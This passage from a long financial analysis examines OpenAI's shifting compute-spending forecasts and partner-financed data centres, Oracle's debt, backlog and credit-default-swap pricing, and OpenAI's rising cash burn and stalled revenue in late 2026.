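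These withdrawals cost OpenAI little, but they are poor evidence that its contracts are flexible, because it left Abilene and Narvik before signing. They don't show what OpenAI could do about the roughly $665 billion it had signed for by the end of March. The developers also lost little, because large companies were competing for space and took over the sites within weeks. If demand for computing power fell, OpenAI would want to leave more sites, and Crusoe and Nscale would have nobody to replace it. After these withdrawals, they may also insist on a signature earlier next time.

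### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion and back up

OpenAI's spending targets moved both up and down during the same months. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the company told investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending and more than $280 billion in annual revenue by 2030. The spending figure looked like a cut of more than half from Altman's earlier $1.4 trillion.

Most of the difference probably came from the dates. Altman's $1.4 trillion covered eight years, to about 2033, while the new $600 billion figure stopped at 2030, before the largest bills. HSBC had worked out a yearly schedule for the $1.4 trillion and expected about $792 billion of it to fall before the end of 2030. The new figure is 24% lower than that. The chip deals in Altman's total, most of them not binding, may account for some of this remaining gap.

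Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that by July the forecast had risen to about $750 billion. In September the Financial Times published figures from a presentation OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. The presentation put spending on "computing power and infrastructure" at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030.

| Amount | Date of the figure | What it measures | Period |
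|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | November 2025 | Altman's total of "commitments", many of them not binding | Eight years |
| About $600 billion | February 2026 | Compute spending that OpenAI told investors to expect | To 2030 |
| About $665 billion | End of March 2026 | Purchase commitments in OpenAI's accounts | The life of each contract |
| About $750 billion | July 2026 | Forecast compute spending | To 2030 |
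| About $856 billion | July 2026, published in September | Forecast spending on compute and infrastructure | 2026 to 2030 |

The $750 billion is a forecast, not a total of signed contracts, so OpenAI can revise it without anyone's permission. Hess and others reported it as a forecast in July, but in September Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, described it both as a forecast and as "dollars committed". Parekh also wrote that it had risen from $665 billion. That figure may have been an earlier forecast, but it is also the total of purchase commitments in the March accounts, so the increase may compare a forecast with a total of commitments. The accounts include payments due after 2030, while the forecast includes computing power that OpenAI has not yet ordered.

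It is less clear why OpenAI would have two forecasts in one month that differ by $106 billion. Stan points out that the higher figure includes infrastructure, so the categories may not match. Infrastructure could cover sites that OpenAI develops itself, but the only one with a published price, a $20 billion project in Georgia, would account for less than a fifth of the gap. The higher figure may also include capacity that OpenAI hoped to obtain through the deal for which it wrote the presentation. That figure may not be comparable with February's forecast either, so it is safer to say that planned spending rose by at least $150 billion than by the full $256 billion.

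The target in gigawatts gives a rough check on these sums. According to Parekh, OpenAI told investors in April that it planned to have 30 GW by 2030. If its capacity grows at a steady rate from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 30 GW at the end of 2030, it would cost about $680 billion over the five years at the average price in the Oracle contract, which is within the range of the forecasts. At that price, 30 GW would cost $400 billion a year. So unless computing power becomes much cheaper, OpenAI would enter 2031 with annual computing bills larger than the $350 billion of revenue it expects in 2030.

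### How cash burn can fall while spending rises

The July presentation, as reported in the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*, put OpenAI's cash burn for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion, down from a May forecast of about $305 billion. OpenAI expected revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 and to total $840 billion over the five years.

Compute and infrastructure would therefore cost $16 billion more than OpenAI collects from customers. If OpenAI pays those costs entirely in cash, the remaining $262 billion of cash burn would go to salaries, marketing and everything else.

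Cash burn falls if revenue rises by more than spending. OpenAI raised its revenue forecast for 2030 to $350 billion, about 25% more than in February. If it raised its forecasts for the other years in the same proportion, its total forecast rose by about $168 billion. Recent sales gave the higher forecast some support. New models had increased OpenAI's annualized revenue by about 20% in July, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's account of the presentation, *OpenAI算了笔惊人的账* (2026). Parekh puts the July level at more than $40 billion.

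Higher revenue alone would not be enough. Suppose the February plan had also implied $305 billion of cash burn. To spend $256 billion more and burn $27 billion less, OpenAI would need another $283 billion. The extra revenue would supply $168 billion, leaving $115 billion unexplained.

Stan explains the gap by saying that partners, not OpenAI, finance much of the construction. If OpenAI builds a hypothetical $10 billion site that opens at the start of 2030, the full cost adds to its cash burn by the end of that year. If a partner builds the site and charges OpenAI $2.5 billion a year for five years, only $2.5 billion is added by then, and OpenAI owes the other $10 billion afterwards. A presentation that listed the site's full cost under infrastructure would show the same spending in both cases. Partner financing can therefore make the forecast look better by moving payments past 2030, even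 though OpenAI pays more in the end. But partner financing cannot explain the gap if the $856 billion includes only OpenAI's own payments.

The apparent conflict may also come from the dates being compared, since the fall in cash burn is measured from May and the rise in spending from February. If OpenAI had already raised its spending forecast by May, the two did not move in opposite directions.

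Even the lower burn exceeds the money OpenAI has lined up. It began 2026 with $40 billion of cash and securities, and the funding round adds $122 billion if Amazon pays in full. That leaves $116 billion to raise by the end of 2030, or $151 billion if Amazon's conditions are not met. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was on course to use up the $122 billion by 2028. Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data-centre business expect a large part of their future revenue to come from OpenAI, so they depend on it raising the remaining money.

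### From "partnering rather than owning" to "own, partner, or buy"

Friar's descriptions of the strategy changed over the same period. In January she wrote of "partnering rather than owning". On July 31, in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), she wrote that the company "can own, partner, or buy", depending on what serves customers and makes economic sense. On September 8, Friar wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that OpenAI builds "where designing components together improves performance or cost" and uses partners where they have the best option. Neither post mentions keeping the balance sheet light.

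Her stated reason for using partners also changed. In January, it was mainly to avoid tying up capital. By September, she presented the choice between building and partnering as an engineering decision. Having just raised $122 billion, OpenAI can give more weight to performance, and investors who may soon buy its shares will want to know what it has that Amazon or Oracle could not sell to a rival.

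Her claim about caution became a little more specific in July, when she listed the "real demand signals" she had mentioned in January, including user growth, promises from business customers, and how fully OpenAI uses its machines. She added that "technical and commercial milestones help determine when projects advance". The Abilene expansion fits this, since OpenAI held back when the timing was wrong. But milestones that affect when a project starts don't help if demand falls after OpenAI has signed for it, and she still did not mention a right to buy less.

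Friar also argued that OpenAI was getting more out of its existing machines. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped rewrite the software that serves customers, cutting the cost of serving them by 20%, so the same budget can handle 25% more work. The day before the July post, OpenAI had cut the price of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, so customers have to use five times as much of it to bring in the same revenue. Lower prices may win business from Anthropic and from cheap Chinese models, but they make it harder to predict how much revenue another gigawatt will bring.

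### The Jalapeño chip

OpenAI's best example of joint design is Jalapeño, its first chip, developed with Broadcom for inference (running a model that has already been trained). In September Friar wrote that OpenAI planned to start installing it by the end of the year, alongside chips from Nvidia, AMD and others. That would just meet the schedule OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025.

In a set of tests called InferenceX, Jalapeño produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as the commercial systems it was compared with, according to Friar. Its answers took 28% to 59% as long to arrive. The number of tokens per watt matters because electricity often limits how much computing a site can do. If the result held in practice, a 1 GW site of Jalapeño chips could do as much of this work as a 1.5 to 1.9 GW site using the other systems.

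Real savings may be smaller. The comparison uses the chips' rated power, which excludes the electricity a data centre uses for cooling and networking. It also measures peak output on three publicly available models, while OpenAI mostly runs its own models, and its load varies with customer demand. Friar did not give the chip's price, and a high enough price could outweigh the power savings. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, much of which cannot run on an inference chip.

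OpenAI's custom chip, Jalapeño, also gives it bargaining power, because it can threaten to buy fewer chips from Nvidia. But a data-centre company that installs Nvidia GPUs for OpenAI can rent them to someone else if OpenAI leaves, whereas hardly anyone else has software that runs on Jalapeño. A partner or its lender will therefore want a firmer promise before paying for a building full of Jalapeño chips, which leaves OpenAI less flexibility. OpenAI can avoid this by buying the chips itself, but then it needs the capital that the light balance sheet was meant to save.

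### Whether the strategy changed

Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centres, left in August 2026 after 17 months. OpenAI confirmed his departure but gave no reason, and had not named a successor by August 26, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*. The article describes a move away from Stargate and towards renting compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Friar's new wording suggests almost the opposite, though one executive's departure is weak evidence of a shift in either direction.

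Both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI gave up direct deals with developers in Texas and Norway, and it will rent the Norwegian machines through a cloud company. But it also designed a chip, specified more of the equipment in its partners' buildings and started developing some sites of its own. It wanted more control over how its computing power worked without paying for the construction. Friar's remarks at Davos in January show that it was already moving that way before she changed her wording.

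The way OpenAI finances its compute changed much less. Its capital expenditure in the first quarter was only $46 million, its largest new purchase was another cloud contract, and in Ohio it relied on Nvidia's credit much as it had relied on Oracle's at Abilene. In July Friar still described long-term partnerships as a source of "financing, infrastructure, and operating expertise". So the new wording mostly describes a strategy OpenAI was already following, with the option to own more later.

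The $20 billion data centre in Georgia could be the first real departure from the "light balance sheet" strategy. Webrazzi's *OpenAI’ın bilgi işlem harcaması 2030’a kadar 750 milyar dolara ulaşabilir* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was developing it, but not who would own it. If OpenAI pays for it over two years, its capital expenditure will rise by about $2.5 billion a quarter, more than 50 times the total for the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI could also develop the data centre without owning it, in which case the spending would appear in a partner's accounts.

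## Oracle's debt and its dependence on OpenAI, July to December 2026

OpenAI's balance sheet stayed light in 2026 partly because Oracle took on more debt and other commitments. Oracle must pay its bondholders, landlords and equipment suppliers whether or not OpenAI pays Oracle, so it is the clearest test of what happens to a partner that carries the assets. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk. By November, insuring Oracle's debt cost more than five times as much as a year earlier. Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, argued that Oracle's financial instability matters beyond the company because AI investment is driving much of US economic growth.

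### What Oracle owes

The table uses Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to May 31.

| Obligation | Billions of dollars | On the balance sheet? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and other borrowings | 130.1 | Yes |
| Future payments on leases that had begun | 53.3 | Yes, at a present value of 37.9 |
| Leases that had not begun | 260 | No |
| Purchase obligations, mainly for electricity | 13.3 | No |
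| Cloud infrastructure purchases agreed after May 31 | 19 | No |

These add up to about $476 billion before interest on the borrowings, and only about a third of that was on the balance sheet.

Nearly all of the $260 billion is for data centre leases that start between mid-2026 and fiscal 2029. They run for 15 to 19 years, so they will cost roughly $15 billion a year, compared with $2.8 billion for Oracle's operating leases in fiscal 2026. Discounted at 5.7%, the average rate for Oracle's existing leases, they would add about $164 billion of liabilities as they begin, which is more than all its borrowings. Oracle had also guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of one landlord's debt, due in September 2026.

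Oracle's debt is less urgent than its size suggests. Only $22.9 billion is due by May 2029, and 69% is due after May 2031. Oracle had $37 billion in cash and securities at the end of August, and its creditors can't suddenly demand their money back. But it has been spending far more on construction than its business brings in, and it has had to raise the difference.

### Cash from customers who pay early

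In fiscal 2026 Oracle generated $32 billion of cash from operations and spent $55.7 billion on capital expenditure, leaving negative free cash flow of $23.7 billion. For the next quarter, June to August, Oracle (2026) reported operating cash flow of $23.1 billion and capital expenditure of $28.5 billion, a shortfall of $5.4 billion.

However, $11.4 billion of that cash came from customers paying well in advance for computing power. Without these prepayments, the shortfall would have been $16.8 billion, worse than in any quarter of the previous year. The credit commentator Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, thinks they should not count as operating cash flow because Oracle accounts for them much like loans. Oracle records interest on them, but it has to repay them in computing power, not cash. If a customer prepays and then goes bankrupt, Oracle already has the money.

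The disadvantage of customers paying in advance is that Oracle's future cash receipts will be smaller than its backlog, which includes revenue they have already paid for.

Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the quarter, most of them with customers who prepay or bring their own hardware, according to *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026). Oracle (2026) told investors that, because of their structure, these contracts would not change its plans to raise capital. Such terms shift the cost of chips back to the customer. If other suppliers also insist on them, OpenAI will find it harder to keep its balance sheet light in future deals.

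### How much of the $664 billion depends on OpenAI

Oracle's contracted backlog was $664 billion at the end of August, up $209 billion in a year. According to Dubitsky, Oracle expected about 13% of it, or roughly $86 billion, to become revenue within twelve months.

The annual report gives a fuller schedule for the $638 billion backlog Oracle had in May.

| Period after May 2026 | Share of backlog | Average per year |
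|---|---|---|
| First year | 12% | $77 billion |
| Second and third years | 34% | $108 billion |
| Fourth and fifth years | 34% | $108 billion |
| Later | 20% | not given |

Oracle's total revenue in fiscal 2026 was $67.4 billion, so to earn its backlog on schedule it has to open many data centres on time and collect from customers who are not yet paying for them. Dubitsky counts only one of its five flagship campuses as running, with about 8% of the planned capacity of all five. But Oracle delivered 850 megawatts between June and August, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter.

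Commentators often say that about 45% of Oracle's backlog comes from OpenAI, but Oracle has never published such a figure. The 45% comes from dividing OpenAI's $300 billion contract by the $664 billion backlog, which assumes that the whole contract is binding and that OpenAI has not yet used any of it.

Oracle's accounts can be used to estimate the most that OpenAI could have used of its contract. No customer provided 10% or more of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI accounted for less than $6.7 billion. In the following quarter, it almost certainly accounted for no more than Oracle's entire cloud infrastructure revenue of $7.4 billion. Subtracting both amounts from the contract leaves at least $286 billion, or 43% of Oracle's backlog.

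The 45% estimate of OpenAI's share is plausible, but probably near the top of the range. The share could be lower if part of the Oracle contract is optional, since OpenAI announced it as "up to" 4.5 GW. AIStockWire counted about $65 billion more in signed OpenAI contracts than the commitments listed in OpenAI's leaked accounts. If that whole difference came from the Oracle contract, OpenAI's share would be $235 billion, or 35%. The share would be higher than 45% only if OpenAI had signed other large contracts with Oracle.

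Most of Oracle's dependence on OpenAI is still to come. Their contract averages $60 billion a year, about nine times the most OpenAI could have paid Oracle in fiscal 2026.

### Why S&P cut the rating

In July S&P lowered Oracle's long-term rating from BBB to BBB-, the last step before junk, and its short-term rating from A-2 to A-3. It gave Oracle a stable outlook, meaning it did not expect to change the rating again soon. In *Кредитный риск Oracle вырос до максимума почти 18 лет*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Darth Sahara (2026) links investors' worries to the cost of expansion. Oracle had raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in fiscal 2026 and planned to raise about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027.

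According to Dubitsky, S&P has also warned that OpenAI could provide more than a third of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028 and a larger share by fiscal 2030. Dubitsky treats this as a low estimate of OpenAI's share of Oracle's backlog, but the two measures differ. Oracle's revenue includes a large software business whose customers mostly renew their support contracts every year, so little of that business's future revenue is in the backlog.

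The downgrade cost Oracle little on its existing debt, because about 94% of that debt has a fixed interest rate. The interest on its $5.1 billion bank loan depends on its credit rating, but even the highest rate in the agreement would add only about $14 million a year to what Oracle was paying in May. A cut to junk would do more damage, because many funds are allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds, and Oracle would have to offer higher interest to attract other buyers.

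Dubitsky thinks Oracle deserves a rating six steps lower. He reports that S&P kept Oracle at investment grade in November partly because of the company's "commitment to investment grade". A promise is weak evidence of creditworthiness, but Oracle had also sold $20 billion of new shares over the summer, which diluted its shareholders and gave its creditors more protection.

Oracle's current earnings also support S&P's view. From June through August, its operating profit before depreciation and amortization was $10.1 billion, about seven times its interest bill. Oracle's main bank credit line requires a similar ratio to stay above three. The case for a lower rating depends mostly on the data center leases that have not begun and on whether OpenAI will pay for the computing power those data centers are meant to supply.

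### What a default swap price of 300 implies

By November 12, the annual cost of a credit default swap on Oracle had risen to around 300 basis points, from under 60 a year earlier, according to Dubitsky. At that rate, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost about $300,000 a year.

This price implies about a 23% chance that Oracle will default within five years, assuming its creditors would then recover 40 cents on the dollar, as is commonly assumed in this market. The seller of the insurance would lose the other 60 cents of each dollar insured, so a premium of 3 cents a year breaks even if the chance of default is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, a year. At that rate, Oracle's chance of getting through five years without defaulting is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

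| Swap price | If creditors recover 20% | If they recover 40% | If they recover 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 basis points (a year earlier) | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| 203 basis points (July 2026) | 12% | 16% | 23% |
| 300 basis points (November 2026) | 17% | 23% | 32% |

The implied risk of default rises with the recovery rate because the seller loses less in each default, so the same price covers more defaults.

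The true probability is probably lower than 23%, because the calculation assumes sellers only want to break even, when they also want to be paid for taking the risk. Banks that have lent to Oracle's data-centre projects may also buy swaps to protect themselves, which raises the price even if Oracle's finances haven't changed. The fivefold rise is better evidence than the level, and it shows investors have become much more worried about Oracle. It does not show directly what they think of OpenAI, because these swaps pay out only if Oracle defaults.

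### The New Mexico loan at 90 cents

Dubitsky cites reports that the $18 billion loan for Oracle's Jupiter data centre in New Mexico recently traded at 90 cents on the dollar. He calls this near distressed, though traders usually use "distressed" for loans below about 80 cents. If every lender valued its share at 90 cents, the combined loss would be $1.8 billion.

As at Abilene, the borrower is a special purpose vehicle that relies on Oracle's rent. Banks often sell parts of such loans to other banks and funds, and it is unclear who holds this one now.

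A price below 100 can reflect higher market interest rates as well as doubts about the borrower. In May, Oracle's long-term borrowings were worth 89% of their face value, but they had been worth 90% a year earlier, before most of the worry about OpenAI. Many of those bonds pay the low fixed rates of 2020 and 2021, so they lose value when market rates rise. Construction loans usually pay a floating rate, which protects their price when market rates rise. A discount on the New Mexico loan is therefore more likely to reflect doubts about the project or Oracle, or a bank's wish to reduce its exposure to them.

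The discount mainly affects the cost of the next loan. If an investor can buy the New Mexico loan at 90 cents on the dollar and be repaid in full in five years, the discount adds a little over two percentage points a year to the interest. A developer borrowing for a similar site leased to Oracle would have to offer a comparable return, and so would have to charge Oracle more rent or accept lower profits.

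### What "fully funded" covers

On November 20, a minute after US markets closed, Oracle posted on X that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfil its contract with OpenAI. It had just raised $20 billion by selling debt and shares, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). Oracle called this its final capital raise for the current investment cycle and said that reports to the contrary were "incorrect and wrong". Its shares rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

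"Funded" here means Oracle expects to have enough money to build and equip the capacity it has promised OpenAI. Some of that money is credit from equipment suppliers (vendor financing), which Oracle will have to repay.

The claim also depends on Oracle's forecast that its free cash flow will turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027. Until then, Oracle has to cover the gap between its spending and its income with money it has already raised or arranged. If its data centres open late or its customers pay less than expected, that money will run out sooner. The forecast presumably includes payments from OpenAI, so Oracle's ability to finish the work may depend partly on OpenAI paying for the early stages.

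The claim also does not cover OpenAI's own finances, or the rent Oracle will still owe when OpenAI's five-year contract ends. Developers have to finance many of the buildings, and Oracle warned in its annual report that its capacity could be delayed if they fail to do so.

Oracle's shares closed at $107.18 on December 2, less than half their price at the end of May. Raising another $20 billion from shareholders would therefore require more than twice as many new shares as it would have then. Oracle is aiming for more than $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029, when it expects to start paying for its own growth.

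### The bondholders' lawsuit

Some of Oracle's bondholders say the company should have told them about these risks before they invested. In January 2026, a group including the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan sued over the $18 billion of bonds Oracle had sold in September 2025. The defendants include Oracle, its chairman Larry Ellison, its former chief executive Safra Catz and 16 banks that helped sell the bonds.

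According to Ehsan, the bondholders' main allegations are that Oracle told investors it "may" borrow more when it was already planning to, and that it hid its "heavy dependence" on a single customer, OpenAI. They say OpenAI accounted for about $300 billion of Oracle's $455 billion backlog in August 2025.

On December 2, Justice Andrew Borrok of the New York State Supreme Court refused to dismiss the case. He reportedly wrote that Oracle could not tell a "half-truth" by attributing the jump in its backlog to "certain significant cloud contracts". The bondholders still have to prove that the documents were misleading and that the missing facts were important to investors, but under the Securities Act of 1933 they generally do not have to prove that Oracle meant to mislead anyone.

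Oracle's filings partly support the claim about borrowing and partly weaken it. Oracle sold another $25 billion of bonds in February 2026, less than five months after the first sale. The new 30-year bonds paid 6.70%, compared with 5.95% in September. At a 6.70% yield, a September bond would be worth about 90% of its face value, though changes in general interest rates may explain part of that fall.

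The bondholders also cite $38 billion of loans for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin, which they say Oracle obtained about seven weeks after the September sale. But Oracle's annual report lists no such loan among the company's borrowings. The companies that own the sites probably owe the money, as at Abilene. If so, the loans are not hidden Oracle debt, though they do indicate how much rent Oracle was going to owe.

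Oracle can answer the claim about OpenAI by arguing that investors already knew the $300 billion figure, which OpenAI itself published in September 2025. The bondholders' dates also need explaining, because the bondholders say Oracle signed the contract about two weeks before the sale, which would be too late for it to be in the August backlog.

Outsiders may learn from the case how much of the backlog comes from OpenAI and on what terms OpenAI can leave, whoever wins. The two sides have to exchange documents before a trial, and some of those could become public.

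### Why Microsoft can afford the same dependence

Microsoft's backlog depends on OpenAI about as much as Oracle's does. OpenAI accounted for 45% of the $625 billion backlog that Microsoft reported for the end of 2025, and unlike Oracle, Microsoft has discussed that share with investors.

But Microsoft has a much larger business than Oracle to fall back on. Its operations generated about $136 billion of cash in the year to June 2025, more than four times what Oracle's generated in fiscal 2026. If OpenAI paid only half of an average year's $60 billion bill and the supplier could not resell the unused capacity, the supplier would be $30 billion short. That equals 94% of Oracle's operating cash flow for fiscal 2026, but 22% of Microsoft's for the year to June 2025. Oracle should be generating more cash by the time payments reach that level, though much of the increase is supposed to come from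 OpenAI.

Microsoft also stands to gain more than Oracle if OpenAI succeeds. It received about 27% of OpenAI in 2025 and gets a share of its revenue. Oracle's stakes in private companies were worth only $2.3 billion in May 2026, and most of that was in TikTok's US business. Oracle's reward for financing OpenAI's growth comes almost entirely from the price it charges for computing.

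## Cash burn, falling shares and a stalled funding round, October to December 2026

OpenAI pays Oracle and its other suppliers with money from customers and investors, and both sources became less certain in the last months of 2026. Its annualized revenue stopped growing after September, its expected cash burn for the year rose to $45 billion, and a funding round intended to raise $30 billion had brought in $11 billion by early December.

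### Two ways to count the same sales

On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. Investors had been using a figure of $68 billion since August. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the earlier figure included the full value of sales made by OpenAI's partners, so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's revenue, while the new figure included only OpenAI's share.

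If a business pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, the cloud company might keep $80 and pass $20 to the model's developer. Under Anthropic's method, the developer records $100 of revenue and $80 of costs, while under OpenAI's it records $20 of revenue. The profit is the same, but the lower figure is a better guide to whether OpenAI can pay its bills, because OpenAI never receives the $80. Some of the sales included in the $68 billion may bring OpenAI nothing, since Microsoft stopped sharing its resale revenue with OpenAI in April.

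OpenAI had therefore not lost $18 billion of sales. Accounts differ on who caused the confusion. Cape Fear Advisors writes that investors had scaled up OpenAI's figure themselves, but Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that OpenAI had given them the higher number only a month earlier. If Landymore is right, investors had good reason to trust the company's figures less.

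The revision also casts doubt on Parekh's figure of more than $40 billion for July. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue grew by 77% during the third quarter, so it must have been about $28 billion at the end of June. Growth of 20% in July would have brought it to $34 billion. The $40 billion probably included partners' sales too.

Shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell that day. CoreWeave lost 8%, Oracle 5.5%, AMD and Broadcom about 4% each, and Nvidia 2.9%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August. None of the suppliers had published anything new about OpenAI, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which searched their filings. Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026) reported that technology share futures recovered the next day.

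### November's sell-off and Anthropic's listing

After a brief recovery, shares of Oracle and the neoclouds fell again on October 14 over worries about CoreWeave's debt (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*). By November 6, Nvidia's shares were 21.4% lower than a month earlier (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). Landymore attributes the wider fall in AI shares to anxiety about the industry's spending and a possible regulatory crackdown after the midterm elections on November 3.

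Democrats had won both houses of Congress after campaigning for limits on data-centre construction, and voters had approved dozens of local measures against AI projects. On November 5, OpenAI responded with a set of promises to the communities where it builds data centres (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). It repeated an earlier pledge to pay for its sites' electricity and grid upgrades. It also promised to use less power when demand on the grid is high, publish its construction plans and stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials, except for narrow protections for security and trade secrets.

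One of these promises could make it more expensive for OpenAI to abandon a site, which it did cheaply at Abilene and Narvik. OpenAI offered "financial assurances" to protect other electricity customers if a project is cancelled or delayed. If a utility builds a power line for a data centre that OpenAI then abandons, OpenAI would presumably have to cover the cost.

Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing in mid-November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI had put off its own until 2027. The delay spared OpenAI from publishing its accounts during the sell-off but also held up $35 billion of Amazon's investment.

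Landymore reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion, while *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives a figure of more than $100 billion. Banks running a listing can often sell up to 15% more shares than first planned, but that would raise the total only from $81 billion to about $93 billion, too little to explain the gap. The safest estimate is at least $81 billion, four times what OpenAI was trying to raise privately.

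### A $10 billion quarter with a $13.5 billion loss

On November 10 OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue was a record $10 billion, up almost 50% from $6.7 billion in the second quarter and nearly three times that of a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, steep price cuts and AI agents that carry out work for customers.

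News reports gave two different losses for the quarter. The adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion, according to documents the Wall Street Journal saw. This figure excludes $2.6 billion in employee stock compensation, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains. Including it gives the $13.5 billion operating loss that the Financial Times reported.

OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs, excluding stock compensation, rose by $4.1 billion, so each additional dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of additional costs. The 2025 figure was about $2.30, though that includes stock compensation. The trend is good, but losses will keep growing as long as each additional dollar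 of revenue comes with more than a dollar of additional costs.

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the same quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's loss was 24 times as large. The two companies count partners' sales differently, which affects the comparison of revenue but not of losses.

### Why the 2026 burn came in so high

On December 1 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. That was about 80% more than the $25 billion OpenAI had forecast at the start of the year. The company expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027 and to triple its revenue from $35 billion to about $105 billion.

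Disappointing sales explain very little of the overshoot, because OpenAI has cut its 2026 revenue forecast by only $1 billion since July, from $36 billion to $35 billion. The rest must come from spending, which "accelerated sharply" in the second half of the year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

Computing power is the most likely cause, because it is OpenAI's largest expense and the company was growing partly by cutting prices. If the price per request halves, a customer has to make twice as many requests to bring in the same revenue, and each request uses computing power. But OpenAI has not published a breakdown, so training new models may have contributed just as much.

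Operating losses probably don't account for all of the cash burn. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves about $41 billion for the other three. If its burn in the second and third quarters matched its adjusted operating losses, it would have to burn about $20 billion in the fourth, nearly twice the third-quarter loss. OpenAI may also be spending on equipment, construction or advance payments to suppliers, all of which use cash before they appear as expenses. The large prepayments Oracle received over the summer may have included some from OpenAI, though Oracle did not say which customers paid.

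Part of the overshoot may also come from OpenAI paying some of its 2027 bills early. Earlier projections had it burning $82 billion to $90 billion over 2026 and 2027 together, and the new total is $85 billion. But the 2027 forecast depends on revenue tripling, and news two days later made that harder to believe.

### Revenue stopped growing in October

Late on December 3, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November. It had been about the same two months earlier, according to *OpenAI's $50B Revenue Plateau Sparks Selloff Across Nvidia* (Prior, 2026). OpenAI had expected nearly 20% more, or around $60 billion. The Journal blamed slower demand from consumers and businesses. Prior also mentions a disappointing response to GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model only in mid-November, so the response can't explain why revenue was also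 flat in October.

The plateau threatens the forecast for 2027, but not the one for 2026. OpenAI took in about $22.4 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, and annualized revenue flat at $50 billion would add $12.5 billion in the fourth, for a total of $34.9 billion. For revenue to total $105 billion in 2027, the annualized figure would have to grow from $50 billion by 11% every month, ending the year at about $175 billion. It grew by about 21% a month in the third quarter of 2026, then hardly at all for two months. An unnamed source told CNBC that OpenAI "believes broader trend lines remain strong" (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*).

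Investors sold shares in the suppliers again on December 4. CoreWeave fell 12%, and two other neoclouds, Nebius and Iren, fell 11% each. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each fell about 8%. In Tokyo, SoftBank went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026).

OpenAI was only one of the causes. Nvidia was about to miss the deadline for its quarterly filing, and Reuters had reported in November that the SEC was looking into possible accounting issues there. Inquisitr also mentions warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare that companies should upgrade their encryption quickly. It is unclear how much of Nvidia's fall was due to OpenAI. SoftBank's reversal is easier to attribute to OpenAI, because it followed the report on the company and SoftBank has invested heavily in it.

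Anthropic's shares rose 4% the same day. This fits a suggestion by Puru Saxena, founder of the stock research firm AlphaTarget, that OpenAI might be losing customers to competitors while demand for AI held up. If so, OpenAI might still stop paying its suppliers, but they would be more likely to find another customer to rent the machines.

### How long the money would last

OpenAI began 2026 with $40 billion of cash and securities. The $122 billion round in March adds $87 billion, excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion and assuming every other investor pays. Investors sent another $11 billion in November. After burning $45 billion, OpenAI would end 2026 with about $93 billion in cash and funding it can count on.

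The table shows how long that would last under two assumptions. In the first, OpenAI meets its own forecasts and burns an average of $64 billion a year from 2028, as its July projection for 2026 to 2030 implies. In the second, it spends as planned in 2027, but its revenue stays at $50 billion.

| Billions of dollars | Forecasts met | Revenue flat |
|---|---|---|
| Available at the end of 2026 | 93 | 93 |
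| Revenue in 2027 | 105 | 50 |
| Spending in 2027 | 145 | 145 |
| Cash burn in 2027 | 40 | 95 |
| Left at the end of 2027 | 53 | 2 short |
| Money runs out | About October 2028 | December 2027 |

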